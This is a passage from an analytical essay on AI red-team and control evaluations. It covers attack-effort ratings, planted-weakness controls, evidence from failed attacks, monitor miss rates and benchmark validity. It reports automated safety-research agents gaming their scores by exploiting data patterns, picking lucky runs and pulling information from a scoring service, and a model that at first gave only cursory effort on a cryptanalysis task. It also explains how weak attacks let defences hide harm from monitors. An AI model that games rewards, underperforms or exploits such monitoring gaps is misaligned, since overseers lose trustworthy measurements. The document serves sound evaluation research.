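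The points still depend on judgement, as one of Common Criteria's own examples shows. In it, a four-digit passcode has 5,026 permitted values, so an attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour needs about 42 hours on average to find the right one. Common Criteria gives this attack a total of 1 point, but its table awards 1 point for an attack that takes up to a week and another for "easy" access, which makes 2. "Easy" also means less than a day of access, and this attack needs longer, so an evaluator could reasonably choose "moderate" and arrive at 5. The passcode fails at every level with any of these totals, but a difference of 4 points would often change the verdict on a stronger product.

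Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. ENISA has adjusted them considerably. An attack that takes an expert to find gets 5 points for expertise on a smartcard, but only 2 under ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers equipment in protective housings. Specialists in each field agreed on the values for that field, so an evaluator can't borrow them for AI.

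With the wording "state of the art", the required effort rises as techniques improve, without amendments to the text. A points table needs regular revision. ENISA expects to revise its smartcard table as computing power grows and tools become cheaper or more widely available. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also wanted regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

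AI causes other problems for the table too. For security boxes, ENISA divides unattended machine time by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person works about eight. This is sensible for a single computer, but a red team can run a thousand copies of a model at once and fit years of work into a day. Total compute would be a better measure than elapsed time.

The two approaches could be combined by requiring testers to meet a minimum for compute, staff time and access, set on a stated date and verifiable by outsiders, and to go beyond it when better methods appear. The Code's 20 business days are already a small element of this.

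### HAWK

Even a generous minimum for attack effort can suddenly become inadequate. HAWK was a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) intended to withstand quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in the scheme's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. It effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security.

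For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it from the competition. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, regards this as good news because the review process caught the flaw in time.

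That is a fair verdict on the competition, but only because someone kept attacking HAWK after two years without such a result. A certificate issued in the second year could have accurately recorded extensive expert effort and still overstated the scheme's strength. Putting more resources into the old attacks wouldn't have revealed this. The new method moved the whole risk-compute curve, so every earlier estimate of the compute needed to break HAWK was too high.

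This attack would have been hard to rate with a points table. Anthropic's researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The evaluators would have to decide whether access to Mythos counts as expertise, equipment or neither. ENISA's definition of equipment includes online services, but its price bands apply to buying a tool, not to running it for 60 hours. Common Criteria does not rate weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, but the same difficulty would arise with an attack that it does rate.

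The same project also showed that an attacker can have a large budget and still make little effort. Anthropic asked Mythos to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the first runs, the model would not seriously engage with the problem and reported that there was nothing easy to find. It needed several messages urging it to look for new ideas before it found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had accepted the first answers, Anthropic would have had a report that no attack had succeeded, despite a very capable attacker and a large computing budget.

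## Testing whether the attack was strong enough

A record of the red team's effort helps readers interpret a failed attack, but a red team can put a lot of effort into an attack that could never have worked. Testers also need to know whether the attack would have succeeded against a weak defence.

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Suppose patients in a trial do equally well on a new drug and an established one. The US FDA's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that this is evidence for the new drug only if the established one worked in that trial, because two ineffective drugs would also look alike. The FDA calls a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from ineffective ones "assay sensitivity". Researchers can't assume a trial has it, because in depression and several other conditions, drugs known to be effective often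 fail to beat a placebo.

A red team that breaks a defence has shown that its attack was strong enough, just as a trial that finds a difference has shown that it could find one. If the red team fails, it needs other evidence of the attack's strength. It can get some by trying the attack on a positive control, a target that the testers know to be breakable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

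### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, worked out how to make a positive control from the defended model itself. They studied image classifiers whose attackers may change each pixel by a small fixed amount. Their test alters the classifier so that a successful attack must exist, then runs the original attack on the altered version. For each test image, the steps are:

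1. Make one set of copies with small random changes and another set with changes as large as the rules allow.
2. Pass all the copies through the defended model without its last layer, which is the part that turns the model's internal description of an image into a label.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the slightly changed copies, and a different label to the copies changed to the limit. If it can't separate the two sets perfectly, skip the image.
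4. Run the original attack on this altered model and record whether it finds a permitted change that switches the label.

Every copy from the second set switches the label, so the attack always has something to find. The rest of the model is unchanged, so anything in it that obstructed the attack before should still do so. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected any evaluation whose attack scored below 0.95.

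Passing the test is weak evidence that an attack is strong if the planted weakness is easy to find by luck, so the researchers also ran a purely random attack with roughly the same number of tries. They advise testers to start with the hardest version of the test, make it easier until the real attack nearly always succeeds, and then check that the random attack does much worse. For one defence, they compared three attacks that had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32%, 8% and under 1%. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks scored worse, while the strongest kept a perfect score.

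Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack on such a defence has to take the detector into account. For these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test. In one, the attack must find a planted change that the detector misses, and in the other, one that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, so those nine failures confirmed what the field knew. The other two failures were more informative because nobody had yet broken those defences.

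| | First unbroken defence | Second unbroken defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the original evaluation | A coding error changed the model's behaviour during the attack | The attack ignored the detector |
| Original attack's test score | 0.04 | 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions |
| Improved attack's test score | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy under the original attack | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy under the improved attack | 1% or less | Below 12% |

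In both cases the test revealed a bad evaluation before anyone had found a successful attack. This is useful to a reviewer, who would otherwise have to break a defence to show that its designers had tested it badly. The test could also be a useful condition for rewarding an automated safety researcher.

The test passed two flawed evaluations. One aimed its attack at the wrong label whenever the classifier had already misclassified the original image, but the altered classifier makes no mistakes on the original images, so this fault never appeared. The other passed because the planted weakness was so easy to exploit that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defence, so a low score doesn't prove that an attack is useless. All 13 defences turned out to be breakable, so the study couldn't show how often the test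 would reject a sound evaluation of a strong defence.

### What planted weaknesses can miss

An attack that finds planted weaknesses may still miss natural ones. The best evidence comes from fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to other software until it crashes. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 test programs from a bug-finding competition, but none of the 50 natural bugs that earlier reports had identified in the same collection.

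Bundt and colleagues think the location of the bugs may explain this. Most of the planted bugs were close to code that runs on ordinary inputs, while the natural ones were further away. Bugs planted with newer methods were harder to find, but still significantly easier to find than natural ones. Anyone who judged the fuzzers by their 85% success on planted bugs would have expected them to find most natural ones too.

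Planted flaws in language models can also be unnaturally easy to find. Safety researchers often train a known flaw into a model and then test whether auditors can discover it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves traces in the model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. An auditing agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good as agents that could only talk to the model at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

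The planting method can also change the result a great deal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using two ways to plant the behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess. An automated auditor identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination and 22.2% with the hardest, averaged over its tools. On the hardest models, the auditor did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with plain conversation. A tester who had used only the easiest combination would have recommended tools that fail on the others.

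*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests measuring how natural a planted flaw is. For instance, a classifier that tries to tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's should be right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This removes one source of false confidence, but it doesn't show that the planted flaw resembles the flaws a real model would have, since nobody has examples of those to compare it with.

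In a control evaluation, the testers could secretly weaken some copies of the defence, each in a different way, and give them to the red team along with the unaltered one. The red team shouldn't know which copies are weak, or it may search those harder. Drug trials hide from doctors which treatment each patient gets for similar reasons, and the FDA says that knowing the treatment can affect, among other things, how vigorously staff collect data.

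### How much a failed attack proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the evidence in a failed attack. It uses two success rates: q₁ is the probability that the attack succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ is the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. "Safe" means that the risk is acceptable, so q₀ can be above zero. If n independent attacks all fail, the evidence is:

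evidence in bits = n × |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

When q₁ is higher than q₀, each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The last column of the table assumes the testers initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system was unsafe. The first three rows use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the fourth adds a weak attack.

| q₁ | q₀ | Bits from one failure | Bits from five failures | Belief that the system is unsafe after one failure |
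|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 15.85 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 49.7% |

For the first row, (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is 1/9, and the base-2 logarithm of 9 is 3.17. One failure of this attack is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second row's attack, although both succeed against 90% of unsafe systems. The third row's attack is equally likely to fail against safe and unsafe systems, so its failure isn't evidence for either. An attack success rate alone can't distinguish these three attacks.

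Testers can estimate q₁ only with a positive control. Suppose they plant ten weaknesses and the red team finds seven. The best estimate of q₁ is then 0.7, and if q₀ is 0.1, a failed attack on the real defence would provide 1.58 bits of evidence. But the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, and at the lower end the same failure would provide less than half a bit. If planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones, the true q₁ may be even lower.

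Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires systems known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence.

The formula also depends on what counts as one trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, learning from each, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula by counting attempts as trials. At 3.17 bits per trial, counting the hundred attempts separately would make one failed campaign appear to provide 317 bits of evidence.

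### Why rare harms escape

The formula also applies to a fixed set of test prompts, where each prompt is a trial. Kaur uses it to calculate how many harmless results in a row testers need. In the next table's rows about odds, the unsafe system has the harm rate at the top of the column and the safe system has half that rate.

| What the testers want to establish | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
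| The odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Comparing two models takes more tests. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

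The factor testers should aim for depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts with even odds, the evidence has to reduce them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean results at a harm rate of 1%, which is feasible, and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%, which is far more than the public benchmarks Kaur reviewed provide.

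Tests can miss rare harms because safe and unsafe systems both usually pass. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.01% would give no harmful answers 95% of the time, and a model half as harmful would do so 97% of the time, so a pass barely helps distinguish them. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass only 0.5% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that a model's harm rate is lower than that.

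Similar prompts make the problem worse, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. If m is the number of prompts in each group of variants and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of tests is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If AdvBench's 520 prompts fell into groups of 25 variants with a within-group correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. That is too few for the 5% standard, even at a harm rate of 1%.

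Some methods can measure rare harms with fewer tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled answers from a version of the model that they had altered to be more harmful. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's harm rate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 0.01%. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples of the altered model's answers, while 500 samples from the original would usually contain no harmful answers.

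Their experiments also show that judging a model's safety from one answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when given 313 harmful requests once each, with both giving harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports a method that extrapolates from small tests to large ones. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough to warn a developer, but the true risk could still be 1% when the forecast is 0.1%.

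Both methods estimate how an ordinary model behaves on given kinds of input. They don't search for attacks that nobody has thought of, and a model that hides its intentions might not follow the trend. A control evaluation avoids part of the difficulty because its attack policy tries to cause harm. Sample size still matters if the monitor rarely misses an attack. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of a policy's attacks, it must catch 299 in a row.

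### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must describe the same kind of thing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure it accurately (measurement validity).

Published work has broken the coherence condition by counting success differently for different attacks. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older method got a single try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

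Chouldechova and colleagues then tried the simplest possible attack, repeating the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, 50 repetitions produced a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attack succeeded), so these figures aren't exactly comparable either. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

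Even when two rates describe the same thing, the judge can distort them. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two systems and still make one look considerably more dangerous, even when attacks on both have a true success rate of 50%. If the judge recognises 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If it recognises 90% of successes on the second and wrongly counts 30% of failures, the measured rate is 60%. Testers therefore have to check the judge separately on each system and each type of attack.

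The test cases can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests in a benchmark's category of forbidden political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break. A high success rate in that category is therefore weak evidence about safety.

Two control evaluations are comparable only if their red teams have the same affordances and the same number of tries, on tasks where success means the same harm. This is easier to arrange within one organisation than between companies, which use different monitors, tasks and definitions of harm.

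### Too strong to rank, too mild to bound

The same formula shows that an attack can be too strong. More preparation usually increases q₁, but it can also increase q₀. Once the attack beats nearly every defence, good or bad, its success is almost no evidence of whether a defence is good. One success provides |log₂(q₁/q₀)| bits of evidence, which is 3.17 bits if q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, but only 0.08 bits if q₀ is 0.85. If a red team defeats all ten defences it tests, the company learns that all ten are breakable but not which one to use.

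A weaker attack might distinguish between the ten defences, but evaluators would then have to explain why it was the right attack to use. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) examines the case mentioned earlier, in which one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on the test attacks. A developer with these results has to decide which end of the range is more informative about deployment.

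Griffin and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Giving the red team more advantages makes it easier for a developer to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic. But if the red team has few advantages, the developer can't show that the test was conservative, so a good result doesn't put an upper bound on the risk.

H(d), the worst harm the rules permit, is an upper bound on the harm from a deployed AI only if the AI's own attack is no worse than the worst permitted one. A mild test may not permit an attack as strong as the AI's. A strong test probably does, but it also permits attacks that no real AI could carry out, and the bad result may come from one of those.

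A developer can therefore accept a good result from a mild test and explain away a bad one from a strong test. If every result leads to the same decision, the evaluation doesn't influence it, however careful the testers were.

Dismissing a strong attack is sometimes reasonable, for example if it relies on the kind of automated search that worried Shlegeris. But the company should have to give evidence that a real AI could not carry out the attack. Griffin and colleagues call for a "legitimacy argument", an explicit case that results on test attacks support a conclusion about deployment. Making one is hard because artificial features of the test attacks can raise or lower the miss rate, so testers can't assume that their simplifications make the test conservative.

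### Several strengths, fixed in advance

Evaluators could respond by testing at several attack strengths and publishing all the results. Drug researchers do something similar when they randomly assign patients to one of several fixed doses to see how the effect changes with the dose. In a control evaluation, the dose would be the red team's time, computing power and affordances, and effort ratings could help define the levels. In this invented example, the red team makes 100 attempts against each of two defences at each level.

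| Level | What the red team gets | Success against defence A | Success against defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day, no details of the monitor | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | Two weeks and the monitor's code | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | Three months, the code and a model trained to attack | 62% | 60% |

The defences differ clearly only at level 2. The differences at levels 1 and 3 could easily be chance. Publishing only the level 1 results would have made both defences look safe, and publishing only the level 3 results would have given no good reason to prefer B. Together, the results show that B is better against a moderately well-prepared attacker and that neither defence would stop a very well-prepared one.

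The developer should fix the levels in advance, because otherwise it could run many tests and publish the three most flattering. Kaur recommends that laboratories register the criteria for a decision before making it. For example, the developer could commit to deploying a defence only if attacks succeed less than 10% of the time at level 2, and explain why a level-2 red team is at least as capable as the AI. Defence B would pass and defence A would fail. The developer could still argue afterwards that level 2 was unrealistic, but everyone would see that it had changed its mind after a bad result.

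The testers should fix the red team's resources rather than its attacks, since fixing the attacks would make them static. Each level also needs its own positive control. If the level-3 red team finds only four of ten planted weaknesses, its 60% may be well below what three months of good work could achieve.

Testing at three levels takes more work than testing at one. Computing power is also only one kind of strength, so a level-2 team with an unusual idea may do more damage than a level-3 team without one. A developer that knows its monitor well could also guess which level will give a favorable result, which is a good reason to let an outside body choose the levels.

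Reporting results at several attack strengths helps more with the first half of the dilemma than the second. It makes a bad result harder to dismiss, because the developer has already said which result will count. But it doesn't show which level matches the AI, and Griffin and colleagues warn that a monitor could withstand their strongest attacks and still be unreliable in deployment. From the table, a company could fairly claim that defence B is better than A against a level-2 attacker, but not that a deployed AI would get past B at most 5% of the time.

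## What happens when a reward rests on a weak attack

A misleading control evaluation can lead a company to make one bad decision about one defence. If the result is also used to reward an automated safety researcher, the same error affects which defences the agent proposes next and which of them are kept.

Let U(d) be the usefulness of defence d, for example how much work the monitored AI still gets done, and let λ be the number of points of usefulness that people would give up to prevent one point of harm. The true reward is then:

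R(d) = U(d) − λH(d)

Nobody knows H(d), the worst harm the rules permit, so the agent's reward has to use Ĥ(d), the worst harm that the red team found:

R̂(d) = U(d) − λĤ(d)

Ĥ(d) is H(d) minus the shortfall s(d), so the measured reward is also:

R̂(d) = R(d) + λs(d)

The agent's measured reward is therefore its true reward plus the harm that the red team misses. Hiding one point of harm from the red team raises the measured reward as much as preventing it, so an agent that optimises this reward will tend to do whichever is easier. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If training favours defences with high scores, it favours those whose weaknesses the attack happens to miss.

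In this invented example, harm is the rate at which attacks break the defence. Both defences have a usefulness of 90 points, and λ is 1.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True break rate, H | 30% | 80% |
| Share of the breaks that the attack finds | Nine tenths | One tenth |
| Measured break rate, Ĥ | 27% | 8% |
| Shortfall, s | 3 points | 72 points |
| True reward, R | 60 | 10 |
| Measured reward, R̂ | 63 | 82 |

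B wins by 19 points, although A is really better by 50. A much better attack would prevent this mistake, even if it weren't perfect. A would rank first under an attack that still found nine tenths of A's breaks and more than 27/80 (just over a third) of B's.

An attack that finds the same share r of the breaks in every defence causes a different error. The measured reward becomes U(d) − λrH(d), the reward people would use if they cared less about harm. Suppose λ is 1, r is 0.1, and the agent makes a change that adds 2 points of usefulness and 10 points of harm. The measured reward rises by 1 point, while the true reward falls by 8.

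The overstatement also grows as the agent tries more defences and keeps the best. If the true reward and the payment for the shortfall vary independently and follow bell curves, the part of the winner's lead over the average defence that is real is, on average:

real lead = measured lead × σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_s²)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ_s is that of λs(d). If these are 5 and 10 points, the highest-scoring of 150 defences will measure about 30 points above the average, but only 6 of those points will come from a higher true reward.

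Six points is still an improvement. The search becomes harmful when defences with large shortfalls also tend to be worse, as B is. If the correlation between shortfall and true quality were −0.7, the best-scoring of 150 defences would measure about 20 points above the average but actually be about 4 points below it. Trying more defences would then make the selected one worse.

### Catastrophic overfitting

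Researchers have watched this happen in image classifiers. Adversarial training on attacked images tries to solve a problem of the same form:

min over θ of Σᵢ [max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)]

The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ is its error on image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ. The change δ can be anything within the permitted limit. The inner maximum corresponds to H. Calculating this maximum exactly takes too long for a large network, so training estimates it with an attack, and the model learns to do well against that attack.

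The fastest such attack takes one step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then changes all the values at once. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. Training against PGD usually produces models that resist attacks better, but it takes much longer.

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared models trained both ways on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. An attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers tested every model with a version of PGD that took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

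| Attack used in training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under strong PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step, starting from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of size 8, from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of size 10, from a random starting point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of size 16, from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
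| The same, with training stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Two of the models got every image wrong under strong attack, yet their accuracy on normal images was as good as the other models'. Wong and colleagues named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". When it happens, accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to zero, even on the training images.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tracked a model's accuracy under a one-step attack and a ten-step PGD attack during training. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy jumped under the one-step attack and collapsed under the PGD attack. The jump appeared on test images as well as training images, so the model had overfitted to the weaker attack rather than simply memorised its training data.

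They then reran the critical period and measured the model after every batch, with 196 batches in each pass. The model was still robust for the first 140 batches. Its accuracy under PGD had fallen to zero by batch 392 and stayed there until the run ended at batch 784. The model's results against the training attack were at their best just as it lost all its robustness, so a researcher who looked only at that attack would have missed the loss.

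After the collapse, the full-size one-step change was a poor attack, but a change about a fifth as large in the same direction fooled the model far more often. The model gave the right label at the points the training attack reached and the wrong one at points closer to the original image. Normal images were also closer than before to the boundary where the model's answer changes. The true weakness therefore increased while the measured weakness fell, as with defence B.

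A different one-step attack, which chooses how much to change each image, led to the same result for a different reason. The collapse was slower, starting around pass 36 and finishing around pass 65. Larger changes still worked better than smaller ones, but the attack's estimate of the size needed had shrunk until its changes were too small to matter. Fixing the first problem would not necessarily have prevented this one.

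As a counterargument, the table also includes a model that kept 44% accuracy under strong PGD after one-step training from a random starting point. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need a strong attack for the final test but not during training. They suspect that the failures came from a lack of variety, because an attack that starts from the original image changes each pixel value by the full amount or not at all, so the model never trains on anything in between.

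This is encouraging for anyone who needs a reward that takes little compute, but the margin for error is small. Increasing the step from 10 to 16 made the collapse return, even though a larger step might look like a stronger attack. With a different training schedule, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that random starting points stopped working once the permitted change exceeded 8. They judged that none of the explanations they reviewed fully accounted for the collapse.

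Wong and colleagues also describe a check that the researcher can run during training. The researcher regularly runs PGD on a small batch of training images and stops training as soon as accuracy under PGD drops. With this check, the two failed models kept 39% and 40% accuracy under strong attack, but they lost about 15 points of accuracy on normal images because their training ended early. The check takes little compute because it uses the strong attack on only a few images, but it works only because a stronger attack already exists.

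For very small networks, researchers can measure how much PGD misses. Wong and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits and used an exact mathematical method to count the images on which no permitted change could cause an error. For the network trained with the one-step attack, accuracy was 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% by the exact method, so PGD overstated it by about 0.7 points. For the PGD-trained network, the overstatement was about 1 point. The exact method was too slow for networks trained on larger images, and no equivalent exists for a control evaluation.

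An automated safety researcher doesn't adjust a defence against an attack thousands of times an hour, so its shortfall may grow more slowly. But the one-step attack had the advantage of being recalculated for every image as the model changed during training, whereas many safety benchmarks use a stored list of attack prompts that stays the same whatever the agent does.

### What automated safety researchers earn rewards for

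Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026. In the first, from April, Wen and colleagues rewarded agents for the share of a performance gap they closed. A score of 0 meant a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels did no better than the weak model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

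This score involved no attack, since the researchers had the correct labels, but the agents still raised it without doing the intended research. They exploited patterns in the data, selected lucky runs and extracted information from the scoring service. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict. On mathematics and coding problems, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions meant to test whether a method generalised.

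Honest methods did not always transfer either. One of two methods found on chat data worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. When Anthropic tried a leading method on a production model, the gain was half a point, which could have been due to chance.

The leaderboard study from August is more relevant to weak attacks, because some of its scores measure how well a model resists them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Each method then got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.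 The agents could see each other's code and scores, and a team's run lasted up to 48 hours.

Across ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. The table shows how much of the possible improvement the winning method achieved on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
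| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect what the model writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
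| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, but it shows how quickly agents can optimise a score, including any part of it that is shortfall.

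### How the score resists narrow gains

Each failure had between three and five scored benchmarks. For benchmark b, the share of the possible improvement is:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

The agents' reward was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it makes no progress on the third benchmark, its geometric mean is zero.

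Using the geometric mean across benchmarks is a sensible precaution against a weak attack, because a method could earn a high reward from a shortfall only if its weaknesses went undetected on every benchmark. However, it doesn't protect against a weakness that all the benchmarks fail to detect.

The study made usefulness a condition for the reward rather than a term in it. It disqualified a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. These tests were small, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method could therefore lower U(d) by a fair amount without reducing its reward.

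A stricter test of usefulness can change which submission wins. In a longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues also rejected any submission that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The top submission scored 48.0 but failed this check, and the best one that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. Without the check, the agents would have more than doubled their score, largely by making the model less helpful.

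### Attacks fixed before training

The benchmarks for jailbreaks and prompt injections came from public collections, most of them two or three years old.

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that set the reward | HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench | Open-Prompt-Injection and two parts of Tensor Trust, whose attacks come from an online game |
| Held-out benchmark | StrongREJECT | InjecAgent |
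| What is new in the held-out benchmark | A different family of jailbreaks and another way of grading | An agent that uses tools |

The jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests by adding a string of text, giving the model a role to play, or rewording the request. One part of JailbreakBench consists of "artifacts" from an automated attack, which suggests that the results were stored rather than produced by a fresh run against each new model. Chen and colleagues also call their benchmarks "static" when they discuss the study's limits. They never state outright that the attack prompts stayed the same for every method, but this is by far the most natural reading, and it would make these static attacks in the terms of a control evaluation.

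The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test examples. The researchers hid the held-out benchmark from them completely, on an account that only the scoring program could read. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

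These results count against the simplest worry, that the agents had only taught the models to recognise particular benchmarks. A defence that also helps against an unfamiliar family of jailbreaks has probably changed something more general in the model.

They are much weaker evidence about adaptive attack, because the attacks in StrongREJECT and InjecAgent predate all the defences the agents invented. The study also required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the scored ones, in new scenarios or a new format. This is reasonable for testing whether a repair generalises, but an attacker could look for a different mechanism.

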